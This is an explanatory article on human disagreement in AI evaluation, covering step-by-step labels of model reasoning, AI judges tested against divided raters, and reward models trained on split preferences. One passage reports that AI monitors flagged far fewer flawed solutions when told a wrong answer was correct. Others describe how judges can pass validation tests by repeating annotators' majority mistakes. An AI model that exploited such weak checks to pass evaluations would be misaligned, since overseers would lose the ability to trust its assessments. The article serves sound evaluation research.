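A classifier's score is the total penalty for its mistakes divided by the penalty for getting everything wrong. On the same collection of toxic comments that Gordon used, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a score of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that divided the annotators, which carry smaller penalties. Using the penalties in training gave no consistent benefit.

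Gordon's method makes toxicity classifiers look much worse than ordinary scores do, while Kang and Mussmann's makes them look better. When people split 6 to 4 on a comment, Gordon's method counts the four who would disagree with even the best decision, while Kang and Mussmann's counts only the disagreement that a better decision would have avoided. Gordon's figure is useful for deciding whether to automate a decision at all, and Kang and Mussmann's is useful for choosing between two models.

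### Predicting people and judging arguments

A model can match human answers closely and still reason badly. If 40% of readers accept an invalid argument, soft-label training teaches the model to give "valid" a probability of 40%, which predicts the readers' answers well but is a poor assessment of the argument. Reward models, which learn from people's preferences between answers, have the same problem. Singh and colleagues argue that the distribution is the correct target when annotators "legitimately disagree", but the votes alone are not enough to determine when that is the case.

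Predicted disagreement is still useful for flagging cases for a person to check, as long as nobody treats it as a final judgment. This is one of Ni's reasons for studying it. Kang and Mussmann cite medical research in which a model trained to predict disagreement between experts was better at identifying cases that needed a second opinion than a diagnostic model's own confidence was.

Evaluators can therefore ask a model separately whether each reasoning step is valid and what share of annotators would call it valid. If a step gives 7 × 8 as 54, a good model should be almost certain that the step is wrong, and might also predict that one annotator in ten will miss the error. Evaluators can check the first answer with arithmetic and the second against annotators' votes. If the model gave only a 10% probability for "valid", they couldn't tell whether it was unsure about the arithmetic or predicting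 how annotators would vote.

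## Step-by-step labels of a model's reasoning

The earlier examples used invented votes on whether a reasoning step was valid or flawed, but many research teams collect such labels from real annotators. They do so mainly because a model can reach a right answer through bad steps. Two mistakes may cancel out, or the model may guess or remember the answer. A test that checks only answers still gives full credit, and training that rewards only answers can reinforce the bad steps.

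Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used step labels to train an automatic checker. Their annotators labelled solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition mathematics problems. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The checker, called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions had the right answer 72.9% of the time. With a checker trained only on final answers, the figure was 63.8%.

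Annotators could label a step positive, negative or neutral. They used "neutral" for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea, and users of the data could later count these as either positive or negative. A neutral label records one annotator's doubt, but doesn't show whether another annotator would have had the same doubt.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement more directly. It tests whether a checker can find the earliest wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer.

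| Source of the problems | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts unanimous, flawed solutions | First three experts unanimous, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. They discarded about 30%, nearly all because no three of up to five experts agreed. The first three experts were unanimous on only about 46% of all solutions, including the discarded ones. A checker's score on ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the solutions that experts find hardest to judge. Researchers still use the test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, found that a checker trained on automatically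 generated labels did very poorly on it.

The solutions in ProcessBench came from open-weight models from 2024, but newer models also reach right answers through wrong steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied the numbered-step solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics problems. They found an error in 24 (16%) of the 154 solutions with a right answer. This is not directly comparable with the 51.8% for Omni-MATH, partly because only Zheng's experts could count a missing justification as an error.

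### A step that depends on a mistake

Suppose two friends buy seven $8 tickets with a $10 discount on the total. They owe $46, or $23 each. A model asked for each friend's share writes:

1. Seven tickets at $8 cost $54.
2. With the $10 discount, the total is $44.
3. Split between two friends, that is $23 each.

The first step is wrong, because seven tickets cost $56. The second follows correctly from the first, but its result is false. In the third step, half of $44 is $22, so the model has made another mistake, which happens to produce the right answer. The labels depend on what the annotator is supposed to judge:

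| Rule for calling a step correct | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows from what came before | Flawed | Correct | Flawed |
| Its result is true | Flawed | Flawed | Correct |
| It follows no earlier error and contains none | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| Some solution that contains it reaches the right answer | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If one annotator uses the first rule and another uses the second, they will agree only on step 1, even though neither has made a mistake.

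Researchers have used several of these rules. *AutoPRM* (2024) has annotators find the first significant error and labels every step after it incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step and proposes the rule in the last row. That rule assumes that a wrong step never leads to a right answer, but in the ticket example one does.

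Automatic labelling often uses a similar idea. A program has a model continue from a given step many times and treats the step as good if enough continuations succeed. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people reviewed 450 such labels and corrected 46 of them (10.2%), though they may have missed other errors.

### What recent studies asked annotators

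Agreement on step labels varies widely between studies, largely because the annotators were judging different things. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) had people check steps of simple arithmetic and logic. The annotators in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm et al., 2026) judged reasoning about a set of supplied documents, and those in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja et al., 2025) looked for legal errors. The annotators in *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) judged what the reasoning does rather than whether it is correct.

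| Study | What people labelled | Annotators | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether each of about 700 steps is correct | Four of the authors, at least two per step | 87.3% | Kappa 0.42 |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether each of 12,101 steps is sound | Six, two per response | 95.1% | Alpha 0.73 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The first false step in 18 physics solutions | Six | 43.4% | Not reported |
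| Mishra and colleagues | Errors in ten chains of legal reasoning | Three | Not reported | Kappa 0.82 |
| Wang and colleagues | The type of each of 775 steps | Two doctoral students | 51.3% | Kappa 0.51 |
| Jia and Mu | A model's reaction to a planted error, in 500 texts | Two | 97.4% | Kappa 0.93 |

Zhao's kappa of 0.42 is surprisingly low, given that a computer could check every calculation in the data. It is low partly because wrong steps are rare. If the annotators flagged steps equally often, the two figures imply that both flagged the same 43 or so of the 700 steps and only one flagged another 89 or so, which means they agreed on about a third of the steps that anyone flagged.

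The great majority of these disputes concerned steps after a first error. In one of Zhao's examples, a model has to evaluate an expression of the form "not (A or B)". In its second step it drops a pair of brackets, which changes the expression to "(not A) or B". It later writes that "not False" equals "True", which is correct logic but not part of solving the original problem. Annotators will accept this step if they check only the calculation, but reject it if they check whether it contributes to the solution.

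Chu's guidelines contain a similar ambiguity. An inference is valid under their general rule if it follows from the documents or from preceding steps, but their description of an invalid inference refers to preceding *sound* steps. The second step of the ticket example therefore passes the general rule but counts as invalid under the description.

### Why steps cause more disputes than answers

Chu and colleagues collected 2,598 responses from three open-weight models. Two annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the responses, but about whether the final answer was correct in only 0.3%. Part of the reason is that a response has one answer but many steps, and a single disputed step is enough to put the whole response in dispute. If annotators differ on a share d of steps, and disputes occur independently, then the chance of at least one dispute in n steps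 is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d at 4.9%, as in this study, the chance of at least one disputed step is 22% for a response with five steps and 63% for one with twenty. Long reasoning traces will therefore nearly always contain disputed steps, even if annotators agree on 95% of steps.

Chu and colleagues give only this explanation, but their figures suggest that it accounts for the smaller part of the difference. Both annotators judged an average of 4.7 steps per response, so the extra opportunities for disagreement would make disputes about five times as common, but they were about 74 times as common. The rest comes from steps being harder to judge, since any one step was about 16 times as likely to cause a dispute as an answer was. Annotators can check an answer by comparing it with a reference, but to check a step they have to decide what the documents support.

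The annotators reached different overall verdicts (whether all the steps were sound) on only 10.1% of responses. In more than half of the responses with a disputed step, they therefore agreed on the verdict and disagreed only about particular steps.

### Naming what a step does

Wang's two students chose one or two of 15 types for each step, such as *retrieval* (bringing in a fact) and *self-verification* (checking a claim). If a model recalls the year of a battle and then checks it against another date, one student might choose only *retrieval* and the other both types. Strict matching, which requires identical sets of labels, counts this as a disagreement, while lenient matching counts it as an agreement because one set contains the other.

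The students agreed on 51.3% of steps under strict matching and on 83.4% under lenient matching. One of them tended to give a single label per step, so much of the gap between these rates probably reflects how many types each student chose to record. (The reported kappa for lenient matching, 0.832, implies only about 1% agreement by chance. A single random label would match one of two types drawn at random from 15 about 13% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.81.) Lenient matching is reasonable if a team needs only the main function of a step, but annotators can also raise their agreement score by adding a second label whenever they are unsure.

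Overlapping definitions cause disagreement about reasoning steps, as they do with argument schemes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) sorted steps into five categories, and most disagreements were between two that it had already found to overlap. In *ARBOR* (2026), four annotators reviewed 176 steps that a program had flagged for failures such as needless repetition, and confirmed 110 of them. The program also missed some steps because its definition of repetition was narrower than the annotators'.

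Jia and Mu's annotators judged how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers took a correct solution, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer (error propagation), correct it openly ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7"), or silently ignore it and still get the right answer. The annotators agreed on every case of error propagation, but their guidelines defined it as any wrong final answer, so this agreement shows only that people can check answers. Of their 13 disagreements, 12 were about whether the model had openly corrected the error or silently ignored it.

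The study's main labels, which came from a keyword rule and an AI judge, matched the human consensus on error propagation for 96.2% of texts, but on all three outcomes for only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were texts labelled open correction that people called silent bypass, typically because the model had carried on without mentioning the planted error. This happened with 86 of the 119 texts labelled open correction. Depending on which of four versions of its instructions the judge was given, it called between 4.0% and 89.2% of the same 15,336 texts silent bypass. The two people agreed closely, which gives Jia and Mu a good basis for choosing between these versions. The version with the strictest definition of a correction came closest to the human labels, matching 84% of them.

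The human labels also revealed a software bug. In 14 of 35 sampled cases from the hardest benchmark, the software had misread the model's correct answer, so the main labels wrongly recorded error propagation.

### How little ten chains show

The legal study has a higher kappa than either Zhao's or Chu's, although legal reasoning seems harder to judge than arithmetic. Its three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.862, 0.783 and 0.813, an average of 0.82. But these come from only ten chains of reasoning, which probably contained about 55 steps. If annotators found errors as often as in Mishra's larger sample from the same model, a kappa of 0.82 means each pair disagreed on about five steps. Even if the steps were independent, the 95% interval for that kappa would run from roughly 0.66 to 0.97. The true interval is wider, because steps in the same chain share a legal problem and one misreading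 can affect several steps.

All ten chains also came from Mistral-7B, which Mishra and colleagues chose because a small, early model was likely to make many kinds of errors. People may agree less about the subtler mistakes of a strong model. The annotators could also consult a legal expert's answer to each question. The result therefore shows that trained people with an expert's answer can find a weak model's errors fairly consistently. Checking one chain took 30 to 60 minutes, which helps explain why the sample is so small.

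### Three remedies

The most common remedy is to stop labelling at the first error. Lightman's checker learned only from steps up to that point, and Zhao and colleagues deleted all later steps from their data. This works because the rules in the ticket example mainly conflict after a mistake. If every earlier step is true, any step that validly follows from them is also true.

Annotators still have to agree on which error comes first, and Yeadon's results show that this is hard. The table gives the agreement among six people in a pilot study, then the agreement of physicists with a two-model AI debate on the main set of solutions.

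| Question | Among six people | Physicists and AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step contains the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

In the pilot, agreement on the first error rose to 64.3% when adjacent steps counted as a match, so some disputes were about where a mistake begins. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that an abandoned approach does not count as an error, but a false claim made while trying it does. They also told annotators to mark the earliest false statement even if it is harmless. If a solution misstates a height in step 2 but the mistake that determines its answer comes in step 7, annotators mark step 2.

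Labeling steps only up to the first error avoids arguments about which mistake matters most, but it gives the same label to a model that corrects its mistake and one that doesn't. A checker trained on these labels also isn't trained to recognize later corrections.

Another remedy is to ask separately whether a step's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) does this for logic puzzles. One of its categories is for a false premise that leads to a false conclusion, as in the second ticket step. Another, "fortuitous correctness", is for a false premise that happens to lead to a true conclusion, as in the third. Because a false conclusion can follow validly from a false premise, subcategories distinguish inherited errors from new ones.

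Chu and colleagues separate the questions further by having annotators work in stages. Annotators first judge the steps without seeing the model's final answer. They then see the answer and decide whether it follows from the steps, assuming the steps are true. In one example, the model's steps were all sound and established that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but the model answered that *Please Give* had the older director, which did not follow. Alpha for whether the answer follows was 0.80, slightly higher than for the soundness of steps.

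Hiding the answer may also keep annotators from judging the steps by the result. Zheng's experts had the reference solutions, which helped them with hard problems but may have made them more lenient towards solutions with the right answer. The answer they are given does influence AI monitors. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer.

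The last remedy is to have another person adjudicate the disputes, although a different adjudicator might have chosen other labels. In Chu's study, a seventh annotator reviewed 31.7% of the responses. In Yeadon's study, the lead author settled the disputes in the physics data without knowing whether each proposed label came from a person or an AI model. His decisions determined 42 of the 237 final labels, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, which are the best test of whether a checker reads the reasoning. Researchers could report a checker's results on the adjudicated labels separately, so that readers can see whether the conclusions depend on them.

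### Steps that a computer can check

A program can verify some reasoning without any need for human agreement. Zhao and colleagues had their model restate the simplified expression after each step, and a program compared its value with the original's. They kept only the labels on which this program and an AI judge agreed, which left more than 280,000 labelled steps. A wrong simplification can occasionally have the right value by chance, especially in Boolean logic, which has only two values.

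*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) applies the same idea to logical deductions. It rewrites each step as a separate logical problem, and the program Z3 determines whether the conclusion follows. For mathematical word problems, a language model translates the problem into the formal language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. When Isabelle accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether or not readers agree.

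A formal check of a single step can show that the step follows from the previous ones, but not that its result is correct. Z3 would accept the second ticket step because $54 minus $10 is $44, even though the friends do not owe $44. A complete proof avoids this problem because every step has to follow from the given facts, so the proof would fail at the first step, which gives the false price of $54.

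The translation into formal language is harder to verify. If it turns the $10 discount into a 10% discount, the program will accept a valid proof that each friend pays $25.20. A person has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem, and people can disagree about that too.

Other reasoning depends on judgments that no proof checker can make. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the answer depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference solution used ten million, but one million is equally standard. A program could verify the algebra for either number but couldn't determine which one to use. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which favours checks by program over trained checkers, notes a similar difficulty with AI agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was correct and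 researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

One of Mishra's legal questions concerns Marla, a student who is in Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans for afterwards. Her legal home depends on whether she intends to stay there indefinitely. A program can apply this rule, but someone must first interpret the facts to judge what she intends. Formal checking can still reduce annotators' work in cases like this, because they would need to label only the interpretation and not every inference that follows from it.

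## AI judges checked against people who disagree

When no program can check a piece of reasoning and people are too slow or expensive, researchers often use an AI judge. To test a judge, a team usually collects several human ratings for each item in a sample, reduces them to one gold label per item, and measures how often the judge gives that label. If the judge agrees with the gold labels often enough, the team uses it on thousands of items that no person will read.

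This procedure has all the weaknesses of gold labels. It also shares a weakness with soft labels, since both assume that each rater has one answer in mind.

### Two raters with the same view

Suppose two raters have to say whether the comment "Only a politician could believe that" is toxic. Both think it could count as ordinary mockery or as an insult to a group, depending on how broadly the guidelines define toxicity, so each finds both "Yes" and "No" reasonable. But the form accepts only one answer. If one rater picks "Yes" and the other "No", the dataset records a complete disagreement even though they hold the same view.

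*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, which is called their response set. In the example, both response sets are {Yes, No}, so the raters agree perfectly. Forced choice can also hide a difference between raters, because two raters may both click "No" although one of them also found "Yes" reasonable.

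Forced choice is a different problem from rater error. A rater who finds only "No" reasonable but clicks "Yes" by accident has made an error, because "Yes" is outside their response set, while a rater who finds both answers reasonable can click either one without error. Guerdan and colleagues treat forced choice and rater error as separate effects and also model them together. The distinction matters for methods that use repeated labels, such as the one by Gordon and colleagues. Someone who finds both answers reasonable may click "Yes" today and "No" next month, and a method that treats every change of answer as noise will remove their stable opinion that both are reasonable.

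Forced answers alone are not enough to reconstruct the response sets. Here are three groups of 100 raters who would produce identical data:

| Group | Only "Yes" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "No" reasonable | Forced answers | Find "Yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 35 Yes, 65 No | 50 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 Yes, 65 No | 35 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 35 Yes, 65 No | 100 |

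In group A, half of the 30 undecided raters click "Yes". In group C, 35 of the 100 undecided raters do. A website that removes a comment when at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable description should remove it for groups A and C and keep it for group B. But all three groups produce the same soft label, 35%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have instructions for cases where several answers are reasonable. Adding a "Maybe" option for exactly these cases would be enough to specify the task fully.

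### How the usual check can pick the wrong judge

AI judges also have to choose when several answers seem reasonable, and they may choose differently from people. On a set of borderline comments, for example, every human rater might find both answers reasonable but click "No" because they would rather not accuse the writer.

| | Reasonable answers | Forced answer | Matches people's forced answer | Matches people's response set |
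|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes, No | No | – | – |
| Judge 1 | Yes, No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | No | Yes | No |

Judge 2 would pass the usual check and Judge 1 would fail it, even though Judge 1 identifies both readings and Judge 2 only one. Judge 1 would be the better choice for website operators who want to catch every comment that can reasonably be read as toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. On comments rated for toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last. But when decisions about which comments to filter out were based on response sets, Mistral Small matched people's decisions best. Across the experiments, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

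The 31% is the worst case found, and it depends on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers simulated human response sets, varying the chance that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate this chance for the AI judges by asking each model for both a forced answer and a response set. When three models judged the fluency of summaries, it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. People may well vary as much, but the experiments do not establish the right value for them. The simulation also used one value for all the items in a task, although a rater is more likely to see two readings of a sarcastic remark than of an obvious slur.

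If few people would have accepted a second answer, forced answers alone can be enough to select a judge. Comparing the distributions of the judge's and humans' forced answers, using KL divergence, selected nearly as good a judge as response sets did until the chance that a person would have accepted a second answer reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Above that range, a team could have people give both forced answers and response sets for a small part of the sample, then use the result to correct the rest. In the simulations, 100 such paired ratings were nearly as good as complete response sets.

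Response sets also have drawbacks. Considering each answer separately takes more effort, and a rater can avoid a hard decision by selecting every answer. A judge that also selects every answer would match that rater perfectly. Clear instructions for borderline cases are therefore better where a team can write them, because raters then decide on the same basis.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

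Even a well-chosen measure of agreement doesn't show how much agreement is enough. If a judge matches the majority on 68% of items, the result could be poor or excellent, depending on how well a person would have done. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each human annotator in turn. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For tasks with categories, it works as follows:

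1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and the items on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a discount from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Then test whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
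4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Approve the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three people and a judge label 100 reasoning steps as valid or flawed. With the first annotator left out, the judge is closer to the other two on 18 steps, the annotator is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. The judge does at least as well on 78% of steps and the annotator on 82%. The average difference is 0.04 in the annotator's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.634. With a discount of 0.2, the test statistic is

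t = (0.04 − 0.20) / (0.634 / √100) ≈ −2.5

The p-value is about 0.007, so the judge wins. With a discount of 0.1, t is about −0.9 and p is about 0.17, so the judge does not win.

The test deliberately lets the judge in this example win even though it was slightly worse than the annotator. Calderon and colleagues set the discount at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The discount is larger for experts because they are more expensive, so a judge can fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker and still pass. A pass means that the judge is good enough for its price, and readers need to know the discount to tell how good that is.

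Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With simple instructions, at least one model passed the test on eight of them. At least one also passed on SummEval, in which experts rate summaries, when the prompt included four examples. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o matched the majority there on 68% of items, while two experts agreed on 66%, yet it won against none of the three experts. Each expert had judged only about 82 items, and most items had just two labels, so when one expert was left out, only one other remained as the reference. A judge can fail the test for lack of evidence even if it is no worse than people.

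Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed the test for features such as the number of colours but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that wants to use a judge for several criteria therefore has to test it on each one. A model that is good at judging whether a reasoning step is clear may be poor at judging whether it is sound.

### Passing with a divided panel

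Calderon and colleagues expect strong disagreement among annotators to make the test harder to pass, since it is difficult to show that anyone matches an inconsistent group better. Models can still pass, however. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted the relationship between two associated words into 16 types, and two workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both passed on the full dataset, although they matched the majority on only 38% and 39% of items. They usually failed on smaller samples with three annotators and 100 items. Passing on the full dataset showed that the models were as good as another worker, but not that another worker's labels would be useful.

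The scores that Calderon and colleagues use to rank judges can also mislead when one rating is very common. On SummEval, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings, compared with 0.12 for Mistral-7B's. But Mistral-7B did at least as well as the left-out annotator on 62% of ratings, and GPT-4o on only 48%. The researchers attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of labels. A judge that gives nearly everything the usual rating will often be close to the other annotators, but its ratings are useless for telling a good summary from a bad one.

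The same annotators have to label every item for this test, which rules out many datasets. In preference data, for instance, hundreds of people may contribute a few choices each. *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026, removes this requirement by testing a panel of labels rather than individual people. It draws three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times with different samples of items and labels. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than a margin:

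allowed fall in alpha = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

When people disagree more, the margin is larger. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the judge, so the alpha of the mixed panel is roughly a third of the alpha among people plus two thirds of the alpha between the judge and people. This gives an estimate of how well a judge has to agree with people to pass, if there are enough items:

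| Alpha among people | Lowest alpha for the mixed panel | Lowest alpha between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.885 |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.035 |

In the last row, a judge that answers at random could pass. This fits the simulations in *AltRA-Test*, where a random judge started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. But by this estimate, a judge can pass at 0.2 while agreeing very little with people, so a team should also report the alpha between the judge and people.

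The paper tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each case. The task mattered more than the model. High human agreement makes a task clearer, but it also leaves the judge less room for error. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where human alpha was 0.72. None passed on a dataset about persuasion, where alpha was 0.31 for people and 0.18 for the best mixed panel, or on one about loneliness, where it was 0.90 for people and 0.61 for the best mixed panel.

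Adding the judge raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passes. The judge may have been more accurate than a typical annotator in these cases, or it may just have given the most popular answer more consistently, as the model in the earlier simulations did.

### Passing with a mistaken panel

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, a judge gets the best possible score on their measure by always predicting the annotators' majority vote. If the majority is wrong, a judge that gives the correct answer loses points. The earlier example, in which each annotator is right on 80% of items and 10% of items mislead everyone, shows how much this can matter when three annotators take part:

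| Judge | Judge closer to the other two | Annotator closer | Expected t with 100 items and a discount of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 7.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Wrong only on the misleading items | 7.9% | 0.1% | −6.5 |

The second judge passes easily. The perfect judge narrowly fails, because −1.8 is not enough after the correction for three tests. With more items, the discount would let the perfect judge pass too, but it would still rank below the judge that repeats everyone's mistakes. *AltRA-Test* has the same weakness.

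When annotators are mostly right, the test tracks accuracy. One of the 20 datasets consists of small photographs whose correct labels are known, and people labeled 94% of them correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This result is weaker evidence about how the test works on arguments, where annotators are more likely to make the same mistakes.

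Pooling annotators into one panel can also hide disagreement between demographic groups. DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, includes the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all annotators were pooled and each model used its best prompt. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A small group has little effect on a pooled result, so a team that cares how a judge serves such a group has to test the judge on that group separately.

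### Experts who compare professional work

Disagreement is also common among experienced professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. People with an average of 14 years of experience designed the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work from models and people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

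Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons in the public set of 220 tasks. OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the experts' comparisons, and the grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

The five-point difference is larger than it looks because some agreement would occur by chance. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, chance agreement would be 50%. The experts would then be 21 points above chance and the grader 16, which correspond to kappas of 0.42 and 0.32. The gap in accuracy could also be larger than the gap in agreement. If every comparison had a correct answer and mistakes were independent, experts who agree 71% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, and the grader about 75%.

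Many of these comparisons probably have no single correct answer, because experts considered style and layout as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. One accountant might prefer a clear spreadsheet with a small mistake, while another might prefer a correct spreadsheet that is hard to read. A judge that always favoured the correct spreadsheet would disagree with the first accountant every time, even if its reasons were good. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and some models had recognizable styles, so experts may have guessed who wrote what.

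This disagreement can matter less for a model's overall share of wins than for a single verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues generated three answers per task from each model and had three experts grade each answer, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Random differences between experts largely average out over so many comparisons, so the overall share can be fairly stable. If the AI grader consistently preferred polished documents, for example, that bias would not average out. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

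### Rewards from divided preferences

Developers also use human preferences to train models. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give a higher score, or reward, to the answer they prefer. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula in this form:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If 60% of people prefer A, the gap in rewards should be ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training on the vote shares leads to this value. With only the majority label, a larger gap always fits better:

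| Gap in rewards | Implied preference for A | Loss against the 60/40 votes | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.62 | 0.02 |

In practice the gap does not grow forever, because training stops and the model has to fit other comparisons too. The problem can also arise without majority labels, when teams collect only one vote per pair, as many do. If a model is trained on many similar pairs, the votes will split about 60/40 among them and it can learn the right gap. But if it is trained repeatedly on the same few pairs, it may memorize each vote as if everyone agreed.

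People can disagree a great deal about which of two outputs they prefer. *AltRA-Test* reports a human alpha of 0.28 for a dataset of preferences between written responses, 0.12 for two datasets of preferences between outputs such as generated images, and 0.04 for generated videos. If every pair of videos divided people 60/40, with the favourite equally often in first and second place, two people would agree on 52% of pairs, and alpha would be 0.04. The real data surely contain a mixture of clear and divided pairs, but with an average this low, majority labels would badly overstate how much people agree. These figures describe the data, not the reward models trained on them. Singh and colleagues' small classifiers predicted human disagreement better when they learned from vote shares, and the mathematics suggests that reward models would too, but the experiments did not include any.

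A correct gap does not show how strongly people feel. A gap of 0.41 could come from people who are all nearly indifferent or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences. If 60% of people have a gap of 3 in favour of A and 40% have a gap of 3 in favour of B, people choose A about 59% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of only about 0.37. Some patterns of preference do not fit any set of rewards. If three equal groups rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

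### Training a model to please the judge

Developers then adjust a language model to produce answers with high rewards. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. The ideal result of this training has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ (original probability) × e^(reward / b)

A larger b means a stronger penalty. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and the reward model has learned either the correct gap for a 60/40 preference or an exaggerated gap of 4.

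| Strength of the penalty (b) | Share of A with a gap of 0.41 | Share of A with a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Over 99.99% |

The exaggerated gap makes the model nearly certain even under a strong penalty, but the correct gap has almost the same effect under a weak one. Soft labels can therefore make the reward model accurate, while the model trained with it still fails to preserve the split in its answers. If every user needs one answer, giving the more popular one may be reasonable. On a contested question, however, the 40% who prefer B almost never see it.

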